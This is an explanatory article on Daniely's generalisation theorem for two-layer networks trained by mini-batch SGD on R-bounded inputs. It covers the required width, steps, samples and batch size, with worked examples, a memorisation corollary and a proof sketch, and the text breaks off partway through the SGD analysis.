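# Generalisation guarantees for neural networks trained by mini-batch gradient descent on bounded inputs: width, steps, samples and batch size

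## What does a generalisation guarantee for a trained network say?

A generalisation guarantee is a theorem from statistical learning theory that bounds a trained predictor's error on data it was not trained on. For a neural network trained by mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the guarantee relates the network's accuracy to its size, the number of updates, the number of examples in each update (the batch size) and the total number of examples. Daniely (2019), in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, proved a guarantee for networks with one hidden layer that holds at every batch size.

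### Risk and excess risk

Take a network that sorts points on a sphere into two classes. Each input x is a list of d numbers whose squares sum to one, so x lies on the unit sphere in d dimensions; it might be a small grey-scale image after rescaling. Each input carries a label y, either +1 or −1. The network has m hidden neurons (m is its width) and computes

h(x) = u₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + uₘσ(⟨wₘ, x⟩).

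Here ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product, the wᵢ are the hidden weights, the uᵢ are the output weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). The sign of h(x) is the predicted label.

A loss function ℓ scores each prediction. The zero-one loss charges 1 for a wrong sign and 0 for a right one. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, which makes it useless for gradient methods, so theorists usually work with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·h(x)), which is convex and never steeper than 1. The population risk L(h) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the data distribution. The empirical risk L̂(h) is the average loss on the n training examples:

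L(h) = E ℓ(h(x), y)  and  L̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The empirical risk can be computed, but the population risk can't, because the data distribution is unknown. The hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the sign of the network's output disagrees with the label, so a population hinge risk of 0.15 means that at most 15% of points drawn from the distribution are misclassified.

Guarantees bound the population risk relative to a benchmark. Fix a comparison class H of predictors. The excess risk of h is L(h) minus the lowest risk in H, and a typical theorem has the form

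E L(ĥ) ≤ inf L(h′) over h′ in H, plus ε,

where ĥ is the network that training returns and the expectation runs over the random initial weights and the random examples. Suppose the best member of H has hinge risk 0.10 and ε is 0.05. Then the trained network misclassifies at most 15% of new points on average. If the best member of H has risk 1, which the function that is zero everywhere also attains, the theorem is true and tells nobody anything.

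Some such restriction is unavoidable because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) recall in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*. For every learning rule that sees n examples, there is a distribution on which some predictor makes no mistakes but the rule has expected error of at least 1/2 − n/(2N), where N is the number of possible inputs. With a thousand examples and a million possible inputs, this lower bound is 49.95%. An excess-risk bound avoids this problem by placing the assumption on the benchmark instead of the distribution.

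Benchmarks differ from paper to paper, so the same ε can mean quite different things. Daniely compares the network with a ball of functions defined by a kernel and assumes nothing about how the labels arise. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger benchmark, the best predictor of any kind, but needs an assumption about how smooth the target function is.

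### The training algorithm

Training starts from random weights W⁰ and repeats one update T times. At step t the algorithm takes b examples, the mini-batch, and moves the weights against the average gradient of their losses:

Wᵗ⁺¹ = Wᵗ − η · (1/b) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(h(xᵢ; Wᵗ), yᵢ),  i = 1, …, b.

Here η is the step size and b is the batch size. Averaging the gradient over b independent examples leaves the expected step unchanged and divides its variance by b. The theorems often apply to weights other than the final ones, because the standard proofs bound the average loss over all steps, not the loss at the last step. In Daniely's version the algorithm returns the weights from a step picked uniformly at random, and in other analyses it returns the average of all the iterates.

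The relation between batch size b, number of steps T and sample size n depends on where the batches come from. In one-pass training, every batch consists of fresh examples, so n = bT, and doubling the batch size with n fixed halves the number of steps. In an example from *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026), a dataset of 581,012 observations at batch size 256 allows 2,269 steps without reusing any observation, with 148 left over.

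Multi-pass SGD goes through a fixed training set several times, usually in shuffled order, and each complete pass is an epoch. Another version draws every batch at random from the fixed set, with replacement. Zhou and colleagues analyse this version with one example per step. Full-batch gradient descent is the case b = n, where every step uses the whole set. In all three methods, T can grow without new data.

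### Kernels, and the kernel inside a network

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs as an inner product of features,

k(x, x′) = ⟨Ψ(x), Ψ(x′)⟩,

where the feature map Ψ sends each input to a vector, possibly an infinitely long one. The function space of k contains every function that is linear in those features, f(x) = ⟨v, Ψ(x)⟩. The kernel norm of f is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces it:

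‖f‖ₖ = min ‖v‖ over all v with f(x) = ⟨v, Ψ(x)⟩ for every x.

The simplest case is Ψ(x) = x, where the functions are linear and the norm measures how hard a classification problem is. If some unit vector u separates the two classes and every point lies at least γ from the boundary, then f(x) = ⟨u, x⟩/γ has zero hinge loss and norm 1/γ, so a smaller margin requires a larger norm. For a richer kernel that is a power series in ⟨x, x′⟩ with coefficients bⱼ, the function ⟨u, x⟩ʲ has norm 1/√bⱼ, so a high-degree polynomial has a large norm if bⱼ is small.

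The usual comparison class is the set of all functions with norm at most M. Daniely (2017), in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, recalls that for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 and a convex loss no steeper than 1, SGD on the features reaches excess risk ε with (M/ε)² examples. Any algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least a constant fraction of that number. With M = 10 and ε = 0.1, (M/ε)² is 10,000 examples, regardless of the number of features.

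A neural network is not linear in its weights, but close to its starting point W⁰ it nearly is:

h(x; W) ≈ h(x; W⁰) + ⟨W − W⁰, ∇h(x; W⁰)⟩.

The gradient here is with respect to the weights. Once the initial weights are fixed it depends on x alone, so it is a feature map, and the displacement W − W⁰ takes the place of v. The corresponding kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), up to scaling:

k(x, x′) = ⟨∇h(x; W⁰), ∇h(x′; W⁰)⟩.

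The kernel for the hidden weights of the two-layer network, averaged over Gaussian initial weights w, is ⟨x, x′⟩ · E[σ′(⟨w, x⟩) σ′(⟨w, x′⟩)]. With the ReLU, σ′ is 1 when a neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so the kernel is the inner product of the two inputs times the probability that a random neuron is active on both. This probability falls from one half for identical inputs to zero for opposite ones. The kernel of a finite-width network is a random approximation to this average, and much of the theory concerns how many neurons make the approximation good enough.

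The first term of the expansion, h(x; W⁰), is random noise unrelated to the data. Daniely and Zhou et al. both remove it by initialising neurons in pairs with identical hidden weights and opposite output weights, so the network outputs exactly zero before training. The width in Daniely's theorem is therefore m = 2q, where q is the number of pairs.

Training is in the lazy regime when the weights move so little that the linear approximation holds throughout training. The network then acts as a linear model on fixed features. It can still learn, because a small movement of the weights can change the output a great deal if the output is multiplied by a large factor α. Moving the weights by δ then changes the output by roughly αδ through the linear term and αδ² through the curvature. Changing the output by 1 therefore takes a movement of about 1/α, and the curvature contributes only about 1/α,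 which vanishes as α grows. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) uses such a scale factor to make essentially any parametric model lazy, provided its output starts near zero. Daniely's proof uses the same device in the form of large output weights.

Whether training is lazy therefore depends on the network's scaling as much as on its size. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that infinite width does not make training lazy by itself, and that other infinite-width limits can outperform the lazy one. In an experiment in the 2018 paper, with a two-layer ReLU network on 100-dimensional inputs, larger initial weights made training lazier and generalisation worse. Outside the lazy regime, the hidden weights move enough to change the features, which is called feature learning.

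### Two meanings of "bounded inputs"

In most papers, bounded inputs are inputs of bounded length. Gerbelot and colleagues, for example, assume ‖x‖ ≤ 1, which holds for any input on the unit sphere. This assumption keeps gradients from becoming arbitrarily large but does not otherwise restrict where the data lie, so every example could be the same point.

Daniely's 2019 theorem uses a condition on direction. A distribution on the unit sphere is R-bounded if, for every unit vector u,

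E ⟨u, x⟩² ≤ R²/d.

The left side measures how much of the data lies along u. Since x has length 1, these quantities add up to 1 over any d perpendicular directions, so their average is 1/d. R is therefore at least 1, and R = 1 means that the data spread evenly over all directions. This holds for the uniform distribution on the sphere, on the corners of a cube, or on d perpendicular vectors, so the data need not fill the sphere to be evenly spread. At the other extreme, a distribution on a single point has R = √d.

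Real data usually fall in between. If d-dimensional inputs are uniform on the part of the sphere inside a k-dimensional subspace, then R² = d/k. For example, R² = 100 when d = 1,000 and k = 10. In Daniely's theorem, the number of neurons includes a factor of R², but the number of steps does not depend on R².

### Where the excess risk comes from

Let f⋆ be the best function in the comparison class, and let h⋆ be a good stand-in for it among the functions the network can represent, chosen without looking at the training examples. Adding and subtracting a few terms splits the excess risk of the trained network ĥ exactly:

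L(ĥ) − L(f⋆) = [L(h⋆) − L(f⋆)] + [L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h⋆)] + [L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ) + L̂(h⋆) − L(h⋆)].

The first bracket is the approximation part, the error from using a network of finite width. The second is the optimisation part, which compares training losses and depends on how well the algorithm minimised the training loss. The third is the generalisation part, the mismatch between the training set and the population, which Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the statistical error in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*. Older theory often left out the optimisation part by assuming that the algorithm finds the exact minimiser of the training loss. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) traces this part to Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet, who argued that when computing time is the limiting factor, rough minimisation on all the data can beat precise minimisation on a subset.

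The generalisation part is harder to bound because ĥ depends on the examples. The difference L̂(h⋆) − L(h⋆) averages to zero because h⋆ does not depend on them, but the same difference for ĥ generally does not. One approach is to bound the gap between L and L̂ simultaneously for all the networks that training could return, which gives a looser bound when the class is large. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) instead uses stability, which means showing that swapping one training example barely changes the output of SGD.

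Neither remedy is needed if each step uses fresh examples. The batch at step t is then independent of the current weights Wᵗ, so its average gradient equals, in expectation, the gradient of the population risk L at Wᵗ. One-pass SGD is therefore noisy gradient descent on L. The argument no longer involves the training loss, and the excess risk is the sum of an approximation part, L(h⋆) − L(f⋆), and an optimisation part, L(ĥ) − L(h⋆). Each step uses b new examples, so the sample size limits the number of steps. Chewi (2026) shows in *Lectures on Optimization* that, in the convex case, one-pass SGD with single-example batches has excess risk proportional to 1/√n, the same order as exact minimisation of the training loss. Full-batch descent on the training loss needs about as many steps, and each takes roughly n times as much computation.

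The training loss and the population risk need not stay close during the first pass. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed convex problems where, after one pass at the usual step size, the training loss exceeds its minimum by a constant while the population risk is near its optimum. In the three-way split, the optimisation part is then large and positive and the generalisation part is large and negative, so bounding each separately would miss that they cancel.

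This guarantee holds only for the first pass. In the same setting, a second pass at step size 1/√n can raise the excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant. From the second pass on, the worst-case rate after T steps of size η is 1/(ηT) + η√T. The best step size makes this about T^(−1/4), so recovering the 1/√n rate takes on the order of n passes. These worst cases involve non-smooth losses and more dimensions than examples, and practitioners make many passes without such failures. Still, they rule out any general theorem that extends the one-pass rate to repeated passes without further assumptions.

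The one-pass argument also requires the risk to be convex in the weights, and the risk of a two-layer network is not. In the lazy regime, however, the network is nearly linear in W, so a convex loss gives a nearly convex risk. The distance the weights must move is the kernel norm M, up to scaling. For single-example batches the convex bound is then M/√n, which equals ε when n = (M/ε)², the same number of examples as for the kernel method.

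## How many neurons, steps and examples does the bounded-distribution theorem require?

In the lazy regime, one-pass training should need about (M/ε)² examples, the same number as the kernel method. Daniely's theorem proves this for networks of finite width and gives a sufficient width.

### The network, the loss and the training run

The theorem concerns the two-layer network defined above, with inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, 2q hidden neurons and no bias terms. Daniely allows any continuous activation σ whose first and second derivatives stay bounded, apart from finitely many kinks. The ReLU and most sigmoids qualify. The loss must be convex and L-Lipschitz in the network's output, so its slope never exceeds L. The hinge and logistic losses satisfy this with L = 1, but the squared loss doesn't because its slope grows without limit.

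The algorithm draws the hidden weights of the q cancelling pairs from a standard Gaussian and gives the two neurons of each pair output weights +B and −B. Pairing is common. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) traces it to a "doubling trick" in the 2018 paper on lazy training, and Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, lists it as a standard device. However, B has to be unusually large. Daniely (2020), in *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks*, describes his own earlier initialisation as "far from standard" and says it makes training essentially equivalent to optimising the tangent-kernel model.

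A large B keeps training lazy. As B grows, the output weights' contribution to the kernel, E[σ(⟨w, x⟩)σ(⟨w, x′⟩)]/B², also tends to zero, leaving only the kernel of the hidden weights. The comparison class is the set of all functions with norm at most M for this kernel.

Each of the T training steps uses b fresh examples from the data distribution and updates all hidden and output weights with the same step size η. The algorithm returns the weights from a random step.

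### The theorem

Fix d, M, R and ε. Then there are values of B and η, together with

q = Õ(M²R²/(dε²))  and  T = O(M²/ε²),

such that for every R-bounded distribution and every batch size b the returned network satisfies

E L(h) ≤ inf L(f) over f with kernel norm at most M, plus ε.

The O hides constants that depend on the loss and the activation, and the Õ also hides powers of logarithms. Width, step count, step size and B depend on M, R and ε, and one setting of them works for all R-bounded distributions and all batch sizes. The expectation averages over the initial weights, the examples and the random choice of the returned step, so a single run can do worse.

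Daniely's proof gives the bound with its constants:

E L(h) ≤ L(f⋆) + LRCM/√(qd) + LCM/√T.

Here f⋆ is any function with kernel norm at most M, and C is the largest slope of the activation, which is 1 for the ReLU. The term LRCM/√(qd) is the error from finite width, and LCM/√T is the error from stopping after T steps. The step size is M/(LC√T) when the features have unit scale. Neither the bound nor the step size depends on b. Strictly, the inequality holds for a linearised version of the network. The real network adds a further error, which a large enough B makes arbitrarily small. The B required grows polynomially in d, q, T, 1/η and 1/ε. The next section gives the proof.

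Each pair of neurons has 2d hidden weights, so the network's q pairs have 2qd in total. Setting the width term equal to the step term gives qd = R²T. With R = 1 and one example per step, the network has two hidden weights for every training example.

Because B keeps the weights near their starting point, the width in Daniely's theorem only has to make the random kernel accurate. In Zhu's theorem, whose proof the Lean proof assistant checked in full, the output weights are ±1 and the output is divided by the square root of the width, so width alone must keep the weights near their starting point. For 16 inputs in 8 dimensions and a tanh activation, Zhu's theorem needs at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons. Its target is also harder than Daniely's, since it requires the squared training error to go to zero.

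### Measuring R

For a given distribution, the smallest valid R comes from the second-moment matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ]. For a unit vector u,

E⟨u, x⟩² = uᵀΣu,

and the maximum of the right side over all unit vectors is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. The condition E⟨u, x⟩² ≤ R²/d therefore holds for every u exactly when

R² ≥ d · λmax(Σ).

The d eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to E‖x‖² = 1. The largest therefore lies between 1/d and 1, so R lies between 1 and √d.

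Inputs spread evenly over the sphere have Σ equal to the identity matrix divided by d, and a single point x₀ has Σ = x₀x₀ᵀ, so these two cases attain the extremes. No distribution on the sphere has R above √d, so the theorem with R = √d holds for every distribution on the sphere. The width term then becomes LCM/√q, which no longer contains d. An evenly spread distribution needs a factor of d fewer neurons than this worst case.

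For n points xᵢ, each with probability 1/n, R is √d times the largest singular value of the matrix with columns xᵢ/√n. (Daniely's paper omits the √d here, though its own definition requires it.) If the points are independent and uniform on the sphere, random-matrix theory gives R ≈ 1 + √(d/n). In 100 dimensions, that is about 2 for 100 points and 1.1 for 10,000.

R is large when all the inputs have a sizeable component in the same direction. Suppose every input has inner product 0.5 with some fixed unit vector, as can easily happen with images whose pixel values are all positive. Then λmax(Σ) is at least 0.25 and R is at least √d/2, which is half the worst case. Subtracting the mean before rescaling the inputs removes this cause but leaves the correlations between coordinates. One NeurIPS reviewer of Daniely's paper called R of order √d the most common real-world case, in which the factor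 of d is lost, and another asked whether ImageNet is bounded in this sense. The paper does not measure R on real data.

### A worked example

Suppose the loss is the hinge loss and the activation is the ReLU, so L = C = 1, with evenly spread inputs (R = 1) in d = 100 dimensions, kernel norm M = 10 and target excess risk ε = 0.1. If each term gets half of ε, the step term is 10/√T = 0.05, so T = 40,000. The width term is 10/√(100q) = 1/√q = 0.05, so q = 400, which gives 800 hidden neurons. An equal split minimises the product qT, and therefore the amount of computation.

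The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Case | Pairs q | Hidden weights 2qd | Steps T | Examples bT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, ε = 0.1, b = 1 | 400 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| R = 10 | 40,000 | 8,000,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| ε = 0.05 | 1,600 | 320,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| b = 128 | 400 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5,120,000 |

In 100 dimensions, the worst case is R = 10, so 40,000 pairs suffice for any input distribution. Halving ε quadruples both the width and the number of steps, so training takes 16 times as much computation.

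With b = 128 the step count stays at 40,000, but the number of examples rises from 40,000 to 5.12 million. The bound does not improve when the gradient is less noisy, because the standard argument behind the step term uses only the largest possible size of a gradient, as a later section discusses. If only 40,000 examples are available, batches of 128 allow 312 steps in one pass, and the step term grows from 0.05 to about 0.57. The theorem covers every batch size in the sense that a larger batch does not weaken the guarantee at the same number of steps. For a fixed amount of fresh data, the bound is best at b = 1.

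A small R has a drawback, because it also limits how large a function of norm M can be. On an R-bounded distribution such a function has root-mean-square value at most CRM/√d, by the same averaging that produces the width term. The hinge loss at x is at least 1 − |f(x)|, so the best function in the class has hinge risk of at least 1 − CRM/√d. For the ReLU on uniform inputs, the largest root-mean-square value is half of that limit, M/(2√d), which is 0.5 in this example, where M = 10 and d = 100. The benchmark risk is then at least 0.5 whatever the labels are, and the theorem can't guarantee a hinge risk below 0.6, which is worse than guessing as a bound on the share of misclassified points.

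A larger M fixes this but requires more steps and pairs. Suppose the inputs are uniform and the label is the sign of ⟨u, x⟩ for some unit vector u. The function 50⟨u, x⟩ has kernel norm 100 for the ReLU kernel and hinge risk of about 0.08. With M = 100 and the same ε, the theorem needs 4 million steps and 40,000 pairs to guarantee at most 18% errors on average. A smaller M is enough for inputs that fill a 10-dimensional subspace, even though they have R² = 10. With M = 10, the function 5⟨u, x⟩ already has hinge risk of about a quarter, and the theorem needs 4,000 pairs and the original 40,000 steps. So a low R reduces the width needed for a given M, but a given task can need a larger M as R falls.

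### Even polynomials

Kernel norms are abstract, so Daniely derives a corollary about polynomials. It covers polynomials whose terms all have even degree, at most a constant c, and whose squared coefficients sum to at most M². With the ReLU activation, the same q and T as before suffice to reach excess risk ε relative to the best such polynomial, for every R-bounded distribution and every batch size.

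The restriction to even degrees comes from the ReLU kernel, which Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, write in closed form. With ρ = ⟨x, x′⟩ it is

k = ρ(π − arccos ρ)/(2π) = ρ/4 + (1/2π)(ρ² + ρ⁴/6 + 3ρ⁶/40 + …).

The kernel's coefficients set the kernel norm of each power ⟨u, x⟩ʲ, which is 2 for a linear function, about 2.5 for a square, 6.1 for a fourth power and 9.2 for a sixth power. A polynomial with terms of degree 2 and 4 and coefficient norm M therefore has kernel norm at most 6.1M, so the constant hidden in the O is up to 38 times larger than for a function of kernel norm M. Cubes and higher odd powers have coefficient zero, so they have no finite kernel norm. The corollary also leaves out linear terms, although their kernel norm is finite.

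Daniely's statement does not address a problem with the constant term. His class includes constants, since zero is an even degree, but the series has no constant term. On the sphere, the number 1 equals the polynomial x₁² + … + x_d². This polynomial has a coefficient vector of length √d and a kernel norm of about √(2πd), or 25 in 100 dimensions. Learning a constant offset through the hidden weights therefore multiplies the number of examples required by a factor of order d. The corollary's proof works for the allowed degrees from 2 upwards.

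No ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias can learn odd powers above the first, whether or not its training is lazy. The ReLU satisfies max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, so each neuron, and therefore the whole network, is the sum of a linear function and an even one. Basri and colleagues confirmed this by fitting 51 points of cos(3θ) on a circle with 2,000 hidden neurons. The network passed through all the points but was badly wrong between them. The same network handled cos(4θ) well.

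A bias removes the obstacle. Basri and colleagues add one by replacing x with (x, 1)/√2, which keeps the input on a unit sphere. The new coordinate has second moment 1/2, so in Daniely's theorem R² for uniform inputs rises from 1 to (d + 1)/2, and the width in the worked example would rise about fiftyfold. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) instead fixes the extra coordinate at 1/√d, which leaves R at 1. Writing a cube as a combination of even and linear powers then takes coefficients of order √d, which increases M instead.

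*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) had already shown that wide ReLU networks can learn linear functions, quadratic functions and sums of higher powers. Daniely's contribution is the size of the network, which is modest only if the polynomial's coefficients are. For example, suppose the inputs are corners of the cube and the labels are the sign of x₁x₂. Since x₁x₂ is ±1/d, the polynomial d·x₁x₂ outputs ±1 and has coefficient norm d. The theorem then requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, even though the label depends on only two coordinates.

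### Memorising random labels

The same theorem also bounds training loss. If the data distribution is uniform on a fixed training set, each batch is a random draw from that set, and the population risk in the theorem is the training loss. In this case the guarantee covers only how well the network fits the training set.

Daniely applies this to n independent random points on the sphere with random labels ±1, where n = dᶜ for some c > 1. A point counts as memorised if the network's output has the right sign. Random points in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so the function

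f⋆(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ᵏ

with a large enough power k is close to yᵢ at each xᵢ, and the other terms are negligible there. Its kernel norm is of order √n. The points are also evenly spread, with R close to 1. Substituting M² ≈ n into the theorem gives a network with about n/ε² parameters, up to logarithms, that memorises all but a fraction ε of the points after O(n/ε²) steps.

Perfect memorisation requires ε below 1/n, which raises the parameter count to about n³. Daniely avoids this with a finer analysis of how fast the random features approximate this particular f⋆. In the refined theorem q = Õ(n/d), so the network has Õ(n) parameters whatever ε is. With probability tending to 1, it memorises a fraction 1 − ε of the points in T = Õ(n/ε²) steps, or about n³ steps for perfect memorisation. The theorem holds for every batch size and any non-linear activation of the permitted kind.

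The logarithmic factors in this result are large. The proof needs q to exceed n/d by a factor of about (log n)ᵏ⁺², with k > 4c + 2. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, c = 2 and k is at least 11, so the factor is at least about (ln 10,000)¹³, which is more than a trillion. The theorem establishes the growth rate but gives no useful guarantee at this scale.

Experiments suggest that most of this factor comes from the proof. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, fitted the linearised ReLU model to data in 20 dimensions, averaging over ten repetitions. The training error dropped sharply to zero once the number of hidden weights passed the number of points. They also proved that, for random points on the sphere, the linearised model can match arbitrary real-valued labels exactly once the number of hidden weights exceeds n times a power of log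 n. Daniely's theorem requires only the right sign. Gradient flow on the full, non-linearised network also finds an exact fit if the activation is smooth, the neurons are paired and the multiplier on the output is large enough.

Memorisation does not require a large B. In his 2020 follow-up, Daniely starts from orthogonal hidden weight vectors and takes one gradient step on the whole training set. With q neurons, the network then memorises every point in a set of up to dq/log⁴(d) Gaussian points with random labels, with probability tending to 1. The activation must have average slope zero under a Gaussian, which allows the absolute value but not the ReLU.

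About n parameters is also roughly the minimum for a network of this type. Daniely points out that memorising even slightly more than half of n random labels takes at least n parameters, up to logarithms. Montanari and Zhong proved a version of this limit for two-layer networks that have bounded weights and must classify with some margin, and they note that it fails for contrived activations if the margin may be arbitrarily small. For deep networks, *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) constructs networks of width W and depth L that memorise N points with W²L² of order N, up to logarithms. Such a network has roughly W²L weights, fewer than N when L is large. The result does not establish that gradient descent would find these weights.

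Daniely left open the extensions to standard random initialisation and to deeper networks. For memorisation, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) made progress on both in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*. They considered deep networks with smooth activations, standard Gaussian initial weights and layers that do not widen much with depth. If the number of weights between the last two hidden layers exceeds the number of data points by a power of a logarithm, the tangent kernel's matrix on the data is safely invertible, so the network can fit any labels. Their guarantee that gradient descent reaches such a fit still needs a specially chosen initialisation. For comparison, they recall that in practice roughly a million parameters are enough to fit random labels on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, about 20 parameters per image.

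## Why does the theorem hold?

Daniely's proof replaces the network with a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at its initial weights. Both error terms in the theorem then describe that linear model.

### Large output weights make the network behave linearly

Write the output weight of neuron i as sᵢB, where sᵢ is +1 for one neuron of each pair and −1 for the other. Let wᵢ⁰ be the neuron's initial hidden weights, and measure its movement by the rescaled displacement vᵢ = B(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰). Since wᵢ = wᵢ⁰ + vᵢ/B, a Taylor expansion of the activation gives

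h(x) = Σᵢ sᵢB σ(⟨wᵢ⁰, x⟩) + Σᵢ sᵢσ′(⟨wᵢ⁰, x⟩)⟨vᵢ, x⟩ + terms of order 1/B.

The first sum is the network's output before training, which the pairing sets to zero. With independent random signs instead of pairs, this sum would typically be about 20B for the 800 neurons of the worked example, far larger than anything the network learned. The second sum is linear in the displacements, and its features depend only on the initial weights. The remaining terms vanish as B grows.

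The training updates simplify in the same way. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is ℓ′ · sᵢBσ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)x, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at the current output. Daniely divides the step size by B², so wᵢ moves by η/B² times this gradient, and vᵢ, which is B times larger, changes by

−η · ℓ′ · sᵢσ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)x.

The factors of B cancel, so if σ′ hardly changes between the initial and the current weights, this update is an SGD step of size η on the linear model. The gradient for an output weight is σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), which has no factor of B, so with a step size of η/B² the output weights barely change and we can ignore their training.

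Lemma 7 in Daniely's paper uses this to show that, for some B polynomial in d, q, T, 1/η and 1/ε, the expected population risks of the trained network and the trained linear model differ by less than ε for every input distribution.

Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, worked out how large the scale factor must be for differentiable models in general. They multiply the output by α and divide the step size by α². For the squared loss and infinitesimally small steps, they prove that the model and its linearisation stay within ε of each other up to training time T if α is of order T/ε. The earlier bound, from the 2018 paper on lazy training, required T²/ε. Boix-Adserà and Littwin also construct a one-parameter quadratic model for which no smaller order of α is enough. In their setting, a two-layer network of width m with the usual NTK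 scaling has α = √m, so the width plays the role of B in Daniely's network.

### Random neurons can approximate any function in the class

The kernel is an average over Gaussian weights w, so a function f of kernel norm M is the output of an infinitely wide linearised network:

f(x) = E ⟨g(w), σ′(⟨w, x⟩)x⟩, with E‖g(w)‖² = M².

Here g(w) is the displacement of the neuron whose initial weights are w. Two ReLU examples have exact formulas. For f(x) = ⟨u, x⟩ with a unit vector u, g(w) = 2u, so every neuron moves by the same vector. Half of the neurons are active on any given x, each contributing 2⟨u, x⟩, so the average over all neurons is ⟨u, x⟩. For f(x) = ⟨u, x⟩², g(w) = √(2π)⟨u, w⟩u. The root-mean-square lengths of these displacements are the kernel norms 2 and 2.5 given earlier.

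A network with q pairs has only q distinct initial weight vectors. The natural stand-in for f is the average over those:

f_q(x) = (1/q) Σᵢ ⟨g(wᵢ), σ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)x⟩.

Its expected value over the random weights is f(x), so its mean squared error is its variance. The variance of an average of q independent terms is 1/q times the variance of one term, which is at most that term's mean square. Each term has size at most C‖g(w)‖, because |σ′| ≤ C and x has length 1. Therefore

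E |f_q(x) − f(x)|² ≤ C²M²/q,

and the root-mean-square error is at most CM/√q. With an L-Lipschitz loss, the risk rises by at most LCM/√q. This bound requires about M²/ε² neurons whatever the dimension is, although each neuron has d hidden weights to adjust.

The waste is in the inequality ⟨g(w), x⟩² ≤ ‖g(w)‖². It is an equality only if x points along g(w), and evenly spread inputs rarely do. Daniely therefore averages over the inputs first:

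Eₓ ⟨g(w), σ′(⟨w, x⟩)x⟩² ≤ C² Eₓ⟨g(w), x⟩² ≤ C²R²‖g(w)‖²/d.

The first inequality holds because the feature is x multiplied by the number σ′(⟨w, x⟩). The second applies the definition of an R-bounded distribution in the direction of g(w). Averaging over w and dividing by q gives a mean squared error of at most C²R²M²/(qd), so the root-mean-square error is at most RCM/√(qd).

The linear function ⟨u, x⟩ shows where the factor of √d comes from. Its stand-in is f_q(x) = 2p(x)⟨u, x⟩, where p(x) is the fraction of the q neurons that are active on x. With q = 400, this fraction is typically within 0.025 of one half, so f_q(x) is off by about 5% at every x. The error is therefore about 0.05 at x = u, where ⟨u, x⟩ = 1. For uniform inputs in d = 100 dimensions, ⟨u, x⟩ is typically about 0.1 in size, so the error is about 0.005, which is smaller by a factor of √d = 10. The two bounds give 0.1 and 0.01,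 twice the actual errors.

Counting trainable weights also helps explain this. Training only a neuron's output weight gives one scalar feature, while training its hidden weights gives d features, all of them useful when the inputs are evenly spread. If the inputs all lie close to one line, only the component of the displacement along that line affects the output. R is then close to √d, and the bound falls back to CM/√q.

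The improvement holds on average over inputs, not at each input, which matters for memorisation. To memorise n random labels, the target has M² of order n, so the mean squared error over the training points is of order n/(qd). All of this error could fall on a single point, whose squared error would then be of order n²/(qd). Ruling that out with Chebyshev's inequality takes q of order n²/d. Daniely reduces this to n/d, up to logarithms, by using the form of the target, Σᵢ yᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ᵏ. At a training point xⱼ, each neuron's term is a sum of n contributions with random signs, and all but one of them include a factor ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ of about 1/√d. The sum is therefore about √(n/d), and averaging over q neurons leaves an error of about √(n/(qd)) at all training points at once.

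### SGD on the linear model

The remaining error comes from training the linear model for only T steps. Dividing the feature vector by √(2q) and multiplying the step size by 2q gives the features unit scale without changing the sequence of learned functions. The feature vector then has length at most C, and the stand-in f_q corresponds to a weight vector v* whose expected squared length is M².

Let Fₜ(v) be the average loss of the linear model on batch t, and let Gₜ be its gradient at the current weights vₜ. The update is vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − ηGₜ, so the squared distance to v* changes as follows:

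‖vₜ₊₁ − v*‖² = ‖vₜ − v*‖² − 2η⟨Gₜ, vₜ − v*⟩ + η²‖Gₜ‖².

The loss is convex in v, which gives ⟨Gₜ, vₜ − v*⟩ ≥ Fₜ(vₜ) − Fₜ(v*). The gradient on one example is the slope of the loss times the feature vector, so its length is at most LC, and an average of such vectors is no longer than that. Rearranging,

Fₜ(vₜ) − Fₜ(v*) ≤ (‖vₜ − v*‖² − ‖vₜ₊₁ − v*‖²)/(2η) + ηL²C²/2.

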